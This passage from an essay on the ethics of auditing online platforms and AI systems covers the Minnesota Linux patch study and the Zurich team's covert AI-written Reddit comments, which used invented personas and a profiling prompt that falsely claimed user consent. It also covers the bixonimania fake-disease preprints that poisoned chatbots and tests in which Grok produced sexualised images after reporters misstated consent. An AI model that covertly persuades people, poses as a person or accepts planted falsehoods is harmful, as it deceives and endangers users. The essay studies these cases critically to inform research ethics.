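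Three rejections don't prove that Linux's review works well, either. With three faulty patches and no approvals, the exact 95% interval for the approval rate runs from 0% to 71%. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* quotes LWN as saying that reviewers sometimes rejected a patch for reasons other than the bug hidden in it. Developers had also realised that "James Bond" was a false name before the last patch arrived from that account.

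The clean-up produced better evidence that faulty patches get into the kernel. Of the 435 changes, 39 needed fixing, and other developers had already fixed or reversed another 25. Reviewers had accepted these patches, nearly all of which came from people trying to help. Researchers could therefore have studied the problem using old patches, without deceiving anyone. Old patches would not show how often reviewers miss a deliberately disguised flaw, but three patches were far too few to show that either.

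### AI-written comments on Reddit

Users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members, post opinions for others to argue against and award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there from accounts that appeared to belong to people, although the forum bans undisclosed AI content. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* counts 1,783 comments, which earned 137 deltas.

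*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' draft, describes three kinds of AI comment. The first kind, written by a model that saw only the user's post, earned a delta 17% of the time. The second, written by a model that imitated the forum's successful comments, earned one 9% of the time. The third drew on the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the user's earlier posts, and earned one 18% of the time. The rate for human commenters was about 3%.

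Many of the comments included invented personal histories. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers instructed the model that profiled users not to worry about ethics or privacy, falsely claiming that the users had given informed consent.

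The draft states that the university's ethics committee approved the study. In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university said the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and fully comply with the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding, and Retraction Watch learned that the researchers did not follow it. The forum's moderators complained that the team had begun to personalise comments without going back to the committee.

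The researchers told the moderators about the experiment after collecting the data. The moderators told the forum's members after more than a month of correspondence, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but judged the risks "minimal" and saw no good reason to suppress the results. After Reddit announced it would make legal demands, the university said the researchers had decided not to publish. It also promised stricter ethics review and coordination with online communities before future experiments.

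The university's view of the risk is hard to accept. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, judges whether a study is low-risk by comparing it with daily life, as the Common Rule does. She thought posing as a trauma therapist would probably have kept this study from counting as low-risk, because people don't ordinarily share traumatic events. The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless. Yet The Decoder reports that one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

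### When an audit becomes an experiment on people

An audit records a decision by the system under test, and the auditor would get the same result if no user ever saw the material. The Clemson team, for example, measured whether Amazon and Google certified an app. The Zurich team measured whether users changed their minds, which required people to read the comments and respond to them, so those people were the experiment's subjects.

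By this standard, Global Witness was still conducting an audit when it let the harmless election slogan run on TikTok. Thousands of users may have seen the slogan without agreeing to take part, but the group recorded what TikTok did, not what the users thought.

The Zurich team could have turned part of its project into an audit. The Washington Post's *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) reports that the team tried to launch 34 accounts and that 21 of them, about 62%, were shadow-banned within two weeks, which hid their posts from everyone else. The researchers could not see why Reddit's safeguards caught those accounts. A team that wanted to know how well Reddit detects AI accounts could have posted only bland comments and counted the bans, without using a story about rape.

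The Linux study is harder to classify. Wu and Lu recorded what happened to their patches, as auditors would. But the safeguard they tested was a few people reading email, so testing it meant testing those people. The Common Rule counts a living person as a human subject if a researcher obtains information about them by interacting with them. An ethics board can read this narrowly and decide that a study of patch review is about a process. However, the maintainers had replied on a public list under their own names, so anyone who identified the patches could see who had missed an error. The researchers recognised this in 2021, when they asked the people in those discussions for consent before identifying the patches.

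Even studies that only observe users can raise questions about consent. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper that its authors retracted because it had distressed the community it was about. It also cites a 2021 review in which only 13.9% of the studies examined mentioned an ethics board or something similar. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView said they were happy to give data to researchers, especially those who asked first, but would not accept anyone manipulating their members.

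### Did the Zurich team need unsuspecting users?

The Zurich researchers argued that they could not have asked for consent. People in a laboratory know they are in a study and are often paid, so they may not respond as they would to a real manipulator. This is a serious argument, because the danger the team wanted to measure comes from accounts that hide what they are.

But researchers can hide the persuasion without hiding the study. Kalla and colleagues (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, enrolled 3,160 participants and gave some of them a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks this shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21. People who have joined a study may be more alert than forum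 users, and a chatbot differs from a stranger with a moving life story, so the experiment doesn't answer the exact question in the Zurich study. It does test prolonged hidden persuasion on people who had signed up for research.

Researchers can also leave out live users. The moderators noted that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions to test how persuasive its models were. This method is less realistic because it cannot show whether the original poster would have changed their mind.

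Going ahead without permission also reduced the benefit that was meant to justify the deception. The Zurich team did not publish its results, and the Minnesota team withdrew its paper, although both had already deceived the people involved. People can still read about both studies, but neither went through the normal process of correction and publication.

### Is "human experiment" too strong a term?

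Some people think critics exaggerate when they describe tests like the one at Minnesota as experiments on humans. In the comments below LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), a reader called epa described the charge as "manufactured outrage", since nobody had put a drug in Kroah-Hartman's coffee. Epa argued that the critics' logic would also prevent shops from varying their prices to see the effect on sales. Epa's employer regularly sent staff fake phishing emails to see who clicked, which epa considered annoying but hardly comparable to giving people drugs without their consent.

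René Mayrhofer, one of four researchers who had complained to the conference about the Linux paper, replied that harm does not have to be physical and that wasted time counts. He also argued that universities must meet a higher standard than businesses, and that a research team cannot be the judge of its own experiments on people. Another reader replied that someone senior has approved a phishing exercise and employees have normally accepted terms that allow it, whereas the kernel developers had not agreed to anything similar.

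Epa is right that a bad patch is a small harm, and comparisons with the Nuremberg Code, which was written for medical experiments, make it sound much worse than it was. But classifying a test as human research means that somebody outside the team examines the plan. It doesn't forbid the test or equate it with a drug trial, and a board can waive consent if the risk is small, as Clemson's did. The term "human research" is an exaggeration only if read as a measure of harm. In the Reddit case, the term also has less to do with the amount of harm, because the researchers set out to change what people believed.

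Michael Oakes, who was about to become Minnesota's interim vice-president for research and had led ethics boards for 20 years, told Times Higher Education that applying the boards' procedures to computer science was misguided. He wanted university departments to do the job instead. Minnesota's case gives reason to doubt that arrangement, since the heads of the department learned the details eight months after the researchers sent the patches. Oakes did agree that the team should have asked Linux for permission.

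### Who bears the cost?

Paid reviewers have agreed to look at bad material as part of their job, and their employer pays for the time a test takes. In the Clemson study, the employer was either the organisation being tested or its contractor, and could use the findings to improve its review. This makes the burden of the test easier to justify.

Audits take up volunteer reviewers' own time. The TAB was particularly upset by one exchange in which a maintainer tried to teach an apparent beginner how to correct a patch. The contributor already knew that the patch was bad and ignored the advice. The TAB wrote that time is the resource "in shortest supply" in the community, and that the deception hurt more because it came from an educational institution.

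Pay is only a rough guide. Some Linux maintainers do the work for an employer, and Kroah-Hartman is a fellow of the Linux Foundation. Salaried maintainers could be as angry as the volunteers, because they too had tried to help someone who was deceiving them. Paid reviewers can also be harmed. After the Irish ad test, TikTok sent a moderator for retraining, and that person had no more say in being tested than the kernel developers did. An auditor can attribute such failures to the company and ask it not to punish individuals, though the company may ignore the request.

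On Reddit, the harm fell on users. The researchers told critics that their accounts posted about 10 to 15 times a day, a negligible number in a forum with 7,000 daily posts. This is a fair answer to the charge of flooding the forum, but the harm to a particular person, such as someone who discussed sexual violence with an invented survivor, does not depend on how many other posts there were.

The experiment may also have harmed the forum as a whole. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. The researchers added to the problem of bots on the forum before exposing it, though other people may already have been running bots there.

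### Who can agree on other people's behalf?

When researchers cannot ask each person for consent, they can sometimes ask someone with authority over the group, which is called proxy consent. Hurst compares the Reddit moderators to a school's administration. Researchers who want to study pupils approach the school first, because it has people whose job is to protect that space. For the Zurich study, she would have required researchers to get the moderators' authorisation and debrief the users.

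The moderators told members that they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. The researchers should still have asked, because asking for permission protects nobody if researchers do it only when they expect to get it.

A refusal deserves more weight when it comes from someone who represents the people at risk and is not the subject of the test. TikTok would probably refuse Global Witness's ad audit, but that refusal should count for less than one from Reddit's moderators to the Zurich team. The moderators would have been protecting users from a risk to them. TikTok would mainly be protecting itself from an unwelcome result, while the users it might claim to speak for would benefit from learning about a weak safeguard.

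This reasoning does not settle the Linux case, because the maintainers were both the subject of the test and the people who bore the burden of it. The researchers wrote in their open letter that they could not ask the maintainers, who would then have been "on the lookout" for the bad patches. That is true of the individual reviewers, but the team could have approached one or two senior figures, such as members of the TAB, and agreed on a number of patches, a period and a way to stop any that got through. Those people would have had to stay out of the reviews and keep the test secret. A company does much the same when it approves a phishing test without warning its staff. Linux has no employer with authority over every maintainer, so the leaders' agreement would have been weaker than a company's, but far better than relying on the researchers' own opinion.

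Proxy consent has limits even when the right person gives it. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView are volunteers, and most of the forum's members have never dealt with them. If the moderators had agreed to let AI accounts pose as rape survivors, a member could reasonably have objected that they had no right to. The Zurich researchers should have been required to get the moderators' permission, but that permission should not have been enough by itself.

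An outside auditor usually can't find anyone suitable to consent on behalf of a reviewer at TikTok or Amazon, because the employer is the organisation under test. The nearest substitute is a waiver from an ethics board. This isn't consent, since the board doesn't represent the reviewers, but it does mean that someone with no stake in the result has considered their interests. A campaign group or newsroom without a board could ask an outside ethicist or a former content moderator to read the plan and raise any objections before the test begins.

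### Telling people afterwards

In a debriefing, researchers tell people what happened, explain the reason for the deception and, ideally, let them withdraw their data. Hurst considers debriefing essential in any study that goes ahead without consent, and thinks researchers should do it as soon as possible.

None of the three teams fully managed this. The Clemson researchers reported their findings to Amazon and Google but could not reach the reviewers. The Minnesota researchers told the Linux community about their findings before they submitted the paper, but left out the faulty patches. Al Viro, a senior kernel developer quoted by The Cyber Post, said that a list of the test submissions would have made the mess far smaller and might have prevented it. Kroah-Hartman was also unhappy to learn only afterwards that he had been "researched on".

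The Zurich team was in a better position to debrief people, because it knew which users it had replied to. Its accounts had commented on 1,061 posts. In the draft, the researchers analysed only 478 of them, because they discarded posts that had since disappeared. The people who wrote the discarded posts had still taken part in the experiment, so a proper debriefing would have included them too. The team could have sent each poster a private message to explain what the AI model had guessed about them and offer to delete those guesses. The many people who only read the comments would have needed a public notice.

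Reviewers should be able to withdraw their names, messages and other personal details from an audit, but not the company's decision on a test item. If the TikTok moderator who approved 16 false ads could have withdrawn those decisions, voters would never have learned of them. An auditor who cannot identify the reviewer can write a short explanation of the test and ask the company to pass it on.

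## How much harm may a test risk or cause?

Auditors who can't ask reviewers and users for consent can still limit how much forbidden material those people see. Stricter limits protect more people, but the auditor usually learns less.

### Five ways to contain a test

The table runs from the strictest method to the loosest.

| Method | Who may see the material | What the auditor gives up |
|---|---|---|
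| Skip the test | Nobody | Direct evidence about that safeguard |
| Send messages only between test accounts | The auditors and any reviewer the platform brings in | Evidence about ads, public posts and long-established accounts |
| Submit the item and withdraw it before publication | The auditors, reviewers and, after a mistake, the public | Evidence about later moderation |
| Publish the item with a warning | Anyone who finds it | Evidence about the same item without a warning |
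| Publish the item and remove it later | Anyone who finds it in time | Evidence about what would have happened after removal |

Auditors are sometimes right to skip a test because of the harm it could do. Researchers who audited Instagram's teen safety tools left out two of them because testing them meant uploading harmful content. But if auditors always skipped such tests, outsiders would do the least testing on safeguards against the most dangerous material. Auditors can learn some of what they would miss from a company's records or from material that others have already published.

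Sending messages between test accounts is a good way to test safeguards against harassment. Most chatbot tests are at least as well contained, since only the tester sees the answers. Auditors testing ad review usually withdraw their ads before publication. This loses no information if they only want to know whether pre-publication review works, because the platform has already decided whether to approve the ad.

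A warning protects people only if they see and understand it. It can also change the result, as when Google rejected some of the Clemson team's voice apps because they looked like tests. Publishing an item without a warning gives the most realistic evidence about later moderation, but is hard to defend if the item could hurt someone who believed it.

Auditors can also make the test item less harmful, as Global Witness did when it ran a banned TikTok ad that gave the correct date of the Irish election. As a result, the test did not show how quickly TikTok would have removed a false date.

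### Estimating how many people might see it

An auditor who plans to withdraw every ad should still estimate what a mistake would do. Someone may enter the wrong publication date, or the platform may publish an ad early. The expected number of views is:

*number of ads × approval rate × chance that an approved ad goes live × views before removal*

Suppose an auditor submits 40 ads and the platform approves 90% of them. If 2% of the approved ads go live by mistake and each gets 500 views before the auditor removes it, the expected total is 40 × 0.9 × 0.02 × 500 = 360 views.

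Auditors should consider the worst plausible case as well as the average of 360 views. If mistakes happen independently, there is a 48% chance that none of the 36 approved ads goes live, and otherwise the total is at least 500 views. But one wrong setting could publish the whole batch. If there is a 2% chance of that and no other kind of mistake, the expected total is still 360 views, but the mistake would produce 18,000. Scheduling the ads separately and having a second person check the dates both make such a mistake less likely.

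The figure of 500 views depends on quick removal. If each ad drew 12,000 views, about as many as Global Witness's £10 election slogan got on TikTok in under an hour, the expected total would rise from 360 to 8,640. At the same price, £1 would have bought about 1,200 views. Setting the lowest budget the platform allows therefore limits the damage even if nobody notices the mistake.

The 2% accident rate also needs evidence. An auditor who has withdrawn 150 approved ads before any went live can use a common statistical rule to put the upper limit on that rate at about 3/150, or 2%, with 95% confidence. A group running its first test has no such record and should assume a higher rate.

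Views are only a rough measure of harm. If one viewer in 100 believed a false polling date and one in ten of those therefore missed the vote, 360 views would lead to 0.36 missed votes on average. That seems a small risk to take to expose a platform that approves 90% of such ads. The same calculation works badly for an ad that calls for a mosque to be burned, because a single viewer could act on it. For ads like that, auditors need a very low chance of publication, even if few people are likely to see them.

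### Bixonimania, a test that escaped

The estimate also assumes that people stop seeing an item once the auditor removes it. This was not true of an experiment by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg. In 2024 she invented an eye condition called bixonimania and posted two fake preprints (research papers put online before peer review) about it to test whether AI models would treat the condition as real.

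The made-up disease was supposedly caused by too much screen time. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* describes its symptoms as sore, itchy eyes, which many people have at some time and might well ask a chatbot about.

The preprints contained many warnings that they were fake, including the statement that "this entire paper is made up". Their invented lead author, Izgubljenovic, worked at Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California, neither of which exists. One paper thanked a professor at "The Starfleet Academy", and Mind Matters quotes another acknowledgement, to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* adds that funding supposedly came from the University of Fellowship of the Ring and the Galactic Triad.

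Within weeks, major AI systems were describing the disease as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* and Scientific American both suggest that chatbots would still have described it that way in 2025. Three researchers at an Indian medical institute also cited the preprints as genuine in a paper in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal published by Springer Nature. Nurse.org's *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that the journal retracted the paper after the hoax came to light.

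Osmanovic Thunström defends her test by saying that she made the fake obvious to anyone with medical training. In Stokel-Walker's *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real* (2026), published by Nature, she says she chose the name because it "sounded ridiculous". Mania is a psychiatric term, so no real eye condition would be called that. She also consulted an ethics adviser.

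Using the open web also made the test more realistic, because someone who wanted to plant false medical claims would post them where AI systems could find them. They would also leave out the jokes. A closed test could not have tracked the disease from a preprint to a chatbot's answer, or shown that a journal's authors and reviewers would be fooled as well.

The main argument against the experiment is that the warnings were in the wrong place. A doctor who opened the paper would see the warnings, but a patient who asked a chatbot about itchy eyes would see only the chatbot's answer. Patients were also more likely to be fooled, because most don't know how doctors name diseases.

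The researcher also had no reliable way to withdraw the invented disease. Deleting a preprint doesn't remove its claims from models trained on it, other websites or papers that cite it. A wrong name for tired eyes would not harm most people, but someone with an infection might put off seeing a doctor. The Indian researchers should have read what they cited, and they bear most of the blame for their paper. But they had not agreed to take part in the test, and it led to the paper's retraction.

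The Minnesota team consulted nobody before its Linux study, so consulting an ethics adviser was an improvement. But an adviser cannot undo the spread of a made-up disease, so the plan also needed a stopping point. The chatbots' responses answered the main question within weeks. An auditor could then have replaced the papers with a notice explaining the hoax. That would not have corrected every copy, but it would have given chatbots and researchers an accurate account to find.

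Other designs carry much less risk. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable to adversarial hallucination attacks* (2025), Omar and colleagues gave six AI models 300 short medical cases, each with one invented detail such as a nonexistent disease. The models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of answers, depending on the model and its settings. Telling the models to use only validated information reduced the average from 66% to 44%. None of the false details left the test. But the study tested how models handle a falsehood in the user's own message, not one they find on the web.

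To test web search as well, researchers could put fake papers into a private copy of a search index, if a developer gave them access. Otherwise, they could invent something that nobody would base a medical decision on, such as a minor eighteenth-century poet. The result might not carry over to medicine, where developers may take more care, but it would show whether an obviously false paper can reach a chatbot's answers. Inventing a disease is justified only if the research question has to be about medicine.

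Nurse.org quotes Omar as saying that models make more of these errors when a text looks professional and reads as if a doctor wrote it. If he is right, the format of the preprints influenced the models more than the jokes in them did. An auditor who relies on a warning should therefore first test it on the systems that will read it.

### Strain on reviewers and testers

An estimate of public views leaves out the people who see the most forbidden material. In an ad test, these are the auditors who write the ads and the reviewers who check them. In a test of an AI model, a tester may spend hours asking for harmful content and reading the answers.

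Evidence suggests that prolonged exposure to distressing content can hurt moderators. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said that the work had damaged their mental health. The settlement doesn't prove that the work caused each person's illness. But Spence and colleagues (2024), in *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being*, surveyed moderators and found that those who saw distressing content more often also reported more distress and secondary trauma, meaning trauma from exposure to other people's suffering. A survey at one point in time can't rule out other causes, but the results are consistent with exposure causing harm.

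One audit probably adds little to the abuse a moderator reads all day. But a platform may send all the test items to the same person, as TikTok apparently did with the 16 Irish ads. Those ads were unlikely to upset anyone. Forty calls to murder women journalists would be more likely to distress a reviewer, especially one from the group under attack.

Auditors can choose the mildest material that clearly breaks the rule, and use text instead of images where both would test the same safeguard. The calls for violence in Ekō's German ads clearly broke the rules without the AI-generated images, so a few text-only ads would have shown whether the platforms could recognise such calls. The images did make the test more realistic, because extremists use pictures.

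Testing a chatbot can be harder on the tester than reading a bad post, because the tester has to write the request and often play a part. CCDH's researchers posed as invented 13-year-olds, one of them suicidal, in conversations of up to two hours. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse and colleagues (2025) argue that AI red-teaming carries its own mental health risks, partly because testers may have to think like someone who wants to do harm. They suggest borrowing methods from other jobs with similar demands, such as acting, where people learn to step out of a role after work. They argue from related work and do not measure how many red-teamers become ill.

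The evidence on red-teaming itself is less alarming. Ganguli and colleagues surveyed workers after Anthropic's 2022 exercise and found that, on average, they had enjoyed the task. But most conversations lasted only a few turns, and the workers chose their own topics within limits they were comfortable with, so the finding may not apply to someone who grades hundreds of answers about suicide methods. The survey also couldn't show effects that appeared later.

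Letting testers refuse a topic protects them, but it can leave a gap in coverage if everyone refuses the worst topics. The auditor should then hire someone with experience of that material, or leave it out and say so. Auditors can also help testers by showing them images in greyscale, which improved reviewers' mood in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019). Greyscale may make some details harder to judge, so a grader might need the original image in a few doubtful cases.

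Small groups have fewer ways to protect graders than a company with a counselling service does. They can still warn graders in plain words before they start, divide the worst material among them, limit the hours anyone spends on it, and let people stop without giving a reason. An AI grader can sort the answers first so that people read only a sample and the doubtful cases. It will make errors, but a slightly wider margin of error may be acceptable if it saves someone from reading a thousand suicide notes.

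### When a successful test is a crime

For some material, the tester also risks prosecution. If an auditor tests an image model by asking it for child sexual abuse material and the safeguard fails, the auditor may have created and possessed an illegal image. This is a serious crime in Britain even if no real child posed for the image. The legal risk is lower if the model refuses, because the test then produces no image.

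In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that AI developers and public safety organisations faced significant legal jeopardy because testers could be prosecuted if they created illegal images. The Internet Watch Foundation (2025), or IWF, a British charity that works to remove such images from the internet, likewise wrote that testers could commit an offence by creating them inadvertently.

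A chatbot's written answer could also be illegal to keep, because possessing written advice on abusing children is a crime in Britain. Hanson told another peer in *L Hanson to L Davies of Gower* that the government had widened its planned defence for testers to cover advice on grooming, extreme pornography and intimate images of people who had not consented.

Developers and auditors can avoid some of this risk with indirect tests. They can check whether a model refuses related requests that are lawful, or whether a filter recognises a forbidden request when no image generator is connected to it. AISI says companies rely on indirect tests, and it has published a protocol for testing in this area. Such tests are useful, but testers must infer from the results how a system would respond to requests they never made. A model could pass every lawful test and still produce an illegal image.

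When a test involves fake nude images of adults, consent can remove much of the harm. In early 2026, Reuters reporters gave xAI's chatbot Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions. The people in the photographs had consented, but the reporters told Grok they had not, which let them test the safeguard without victimising anyone. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. This method cannot be used for images of children, because neither the child nor a parent can consent to them.

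### The UK's technology testing defence

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that create a defence for authorised testers. The defence covers investigating whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and testing whether the technology can be used to create it. The definition of technology isn't limited to AI.

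The Act doesn't specify which organisations qualify. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), which announced the plan, named AI developers and charities such as the IWF. Its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) adds that the minister could authorise people inside the Home Office or another department. AISI expects only a small number of testers. A newspaper or campaign group could ask for authorisation, but the Act gives it no right to an answer or to approval.

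The defence can cover a long list of offences, with separate lists for Scotland and Northern Ireland. The table gives examples from the list for England and Wales.

| Offence | How a test could lead to it |
|---|---|
| Making or possessing indecent photographs or realistic fake photographs of children | An image model produces one |
| Possessing other prohibited images of children | A model produces a drawing or cartoon that the law forbids |
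| Possessing a child sexual abuse image generator | The tester obtains a model that offenders have adapted, to study what it can do |
| Possessing advice on abusing children | A chatbot supplies it and the tester keeps a record |
| Creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult without consent | The tester uses a stranger's photograph |
| Possessing extreme pornography | A model produces an image or video |

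The list omits the same Act's offences for pornography that shows sex between relatives or an adult pretending to be under 16. It also omits the new offence of making or supplying a tool for creating fake intimate images, although that offence has some defences of its own. The Secretary of State can add offences to the list by regulation, so these omissions may be temporary.

An authorisation can carry conditions, and the regulations can make breaking them a crime punishable by a fine. Testers may also have to pay fees to cover the government's costs. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but they don't vote on individual authorisations, which the memorandum calls "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". The government chose this arrangement because AI changes quickly and ministers want to be able to authorise a new tester without waiting for another law.

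The Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Sections 111 and 112, which contain the power to create a defence and the list of offences, came into force on 29 June. These sections alone do not protect testers. The minister must first make regulations creating the defence and authorise the tester, and the government does not appear to have made any regulations by August 2026.

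A narrower route is the defence for people who work for or assist Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, in its online safety duties. It applies to the new offence of possessing an image generator, which had not yet come into force in August either. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) mentions this defence and a similar one for the intelligence agencies. The Ofcom defence could therefore protect an outside expert while they helped the regulator, but not a group that ran its own test and told Ofcom afterwards.

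The press release also promised that a group of experts would design safeguards against leaks and support researchers' wellbeing. Both will matter, because an authorised tester may have to look at distressing images, and a leak would distribute the kind of material the test was meant to prevent.

### American law and the Grok scandal

American federal law bans possessing sexually explicit images of real children, images altered to show an identifiable child, and computer-generated images that are practically indistinguishable from photographs of a child. Another law covers obscene drawings and other obscene images of children. Neither law has a general exemption for safety research, and the Department of Justice's policy on good-faith security research applies only to the anti-hacking law.

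A person charged with possession has a limited defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them. This might help a tester who came across one image by accident, but it is a poor basis for a planned test. If a model produced an illegal image in response to 5% of requests, a tester who sent 60 requests would have a 58% chance of getting three or more.

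In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects some invented images, striking down a ban on images that only appeared to show children, where no real child was involved and the images were not obscene. But testers can't choose what a model will produce when a safeguard fails. Few lawyers would tell a client to rely on this exception, because the result might be obscene or might resemble a real child whose photographs were in the model's training data.

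Public pressure for better safeguards grew sharply in January 2026. Since late December, X users had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often did so and posted the results publicly. CCDH estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and X restricted the image tool. Reuters ran its tests after X announced new limits and found that those limits still failed with adults.

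In *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem* (2026), a response to the scandal in the New York Times, Stanford policy fellow Riana Pfefferkorn argued that fear of prosecution discourages AI companies from testing whether their models can produce child sexual abuse material. She proposed that Congress create a legal safe harbor for good-faith testing. The British plan is more restrictive, because a minister must authorise each tester in advance. A safe harbor could protect anyone who met its conditions, including outsiders, though Congress could limit it to developers.

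Her argument is strong for companies that want to test but don't dare to. It explains less about Grok, because xAI could have used volunteers, as Reuters did, to test whether Grok would undress adults, without making an illegal image. A company that doesn't run the lawful tests might not run those that would otherwise be illegal, even with legal protection. After the scandal, the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of fake intimate images sue the people responsible, but it doesn't clarify what careful researchers may test.

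### Objections to an exemption

Some campaigners in Britain think the testing defence asks too little of companies. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that the NSPCC, a children's charity, wanted testing to be mandatory for developers. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a member of Parliament asked ministers about the likely effect of such a requirement on 23 January 2026, while the Grok scandal was still in the news. Section 111 does not require testing. The NSPCC's objection is a good reason to add that duty, but the defence would still be needed, because a government could not sensibly require companies to run a test that remained a crime.

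Baroness Doocey said in the same Lords debate that, according to the official who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, chatbots have no intent and so do not trigger platforms' duties on illegal content. If that view is correct, a tester could be prosecuted over a chatbot's answer even though the answer placed no such duty on the company behind the chatbot.

A more basic objection is that a test can create new abuse images. An image may use the face of a real child, or of a survivor whose photographs offenders have shared for years. Kerry Smith, the IWF's chief executive, said that AI tools allow people to victimise survivors again "with just a few clicks", but she welcomed the defence. The objection supports strict limits on how many images a tester may produce and how long they may keep them. One failure is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, so some loss of statistical precision is acceptable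 here, although it would be a serious weakness in a test of election ads.

An exemption could also protect offenders, because someone who had made abuse images for his own use or for sale could falsely claim they were for research. This risk is the best argument for Britain's approach of authorising testers in advance. In ordinary audits, where an honest mistake does limited damage, there is a good case for judging testers by their conduct afterwards. According to the memorandum, the government wanted the power to impose criminal fines in case an authorised tester ignored the safety conditions.

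Advance authorisation makes outside auditors less independent, because a minister chooses them, sets their conditions and can withdraw permission. Section 111 doesn't rule out conditions on what they may publish. A public list of authorised testers and written reasons for refusals would make it harder for a government to favour testers who suit it.

It is also unclear how much abuse material the tests would prevent. The IWF found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from about 13 the year before. According to the factsheet, offenders adapt ordinary models by training them on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. A test of an unmodified commercial product wouldn't show what someone could make it do after such training. The British defence could cover tests of adapted models too, but testing an offender's model doesn't stop him from using it. Testing should do the most good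 before a model is released, while the developer can still change it or decide not to let people download it.

Until the regulations exist, a British campaign group or newsroom should not try to produce this material, even to expose a dangerous product. It can run lawful indirect tests, or study what other people have reported, as the Tech Transparency Project did with Meta's ads. It still needs legal advice, because saving a copy of an illegal image as evidence can itself be an offence. If its staff come across such an image, they should report it to the police or the IWF and leave the copying to people with legal authority.

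## What should auditors disclose, to whom and when?

An auditor who has finished a test can report it to the company, the public and a regulator. The company needs enough detail to find the fault, including the text of each ad or prompt, the account that sent it and the time of each decision. The public needs to know how often the safeguard failed and how people can protect themselves, for example by checking a polling date with an election office. A regulator should get the full evidence, including items too dangerous to publish, because it may have the power to demand the company's records.

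Auditors should usually tell the company first, so that it can correct mistakes and start on a fix. But if they have reason to think the company will tidy up the evidence, as Meta did when Japanese regulators searched its Ad Library, they should tell the regulator first.

### Coordinated disclosure in software security

Software security has the most developed routine for telling a company before the public. It usually goes like this:

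1. The finder privately sends the company a report that lets its engineers reproduce the flaw.
2. The company acknowledges the report, reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. The two sides agree on a publication date. Many finders allow up to 90 days, or much less if attackers are already using the flaw.
4. The company writes a fix. If other firms distribute the same software, it sends them the fix under an embargo, which means they keep quiet until a set time while they prepare their own versions.
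5. Everyone releases the fix together, with a notice that carries a CVE number, the flaw's entry in a public catalogue.
6. The finder publishes the details, sometimes after a further delay so that users can install the fix.

The purpose is to shorten the time in which attackers know about a flaw and users have no protection from it.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers released fixes for two flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server.

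The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of the flaws to 2024, when a developer noticed the first signs of it while fixing a different problem. Nobody had found a way to exploit it, and every repair had drawbacks, such as breaking other software. The security team decided by consensus and could not agree on a repair, so the work stalled repeatedly. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported that attackers could use the flaw to take over servers, and OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day. The fix became the Foundation's top security priority and was released 71 days later.

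The developers had planned to release the fix on 22 October, but the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online two days earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that one person responsible had not known about the embargo. Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, writes that copies kept circulating after Calif deleted the video, and that they helped other people develop attacks. The Foundation brought the release forward by only one day because distributors were still packaging the fix.

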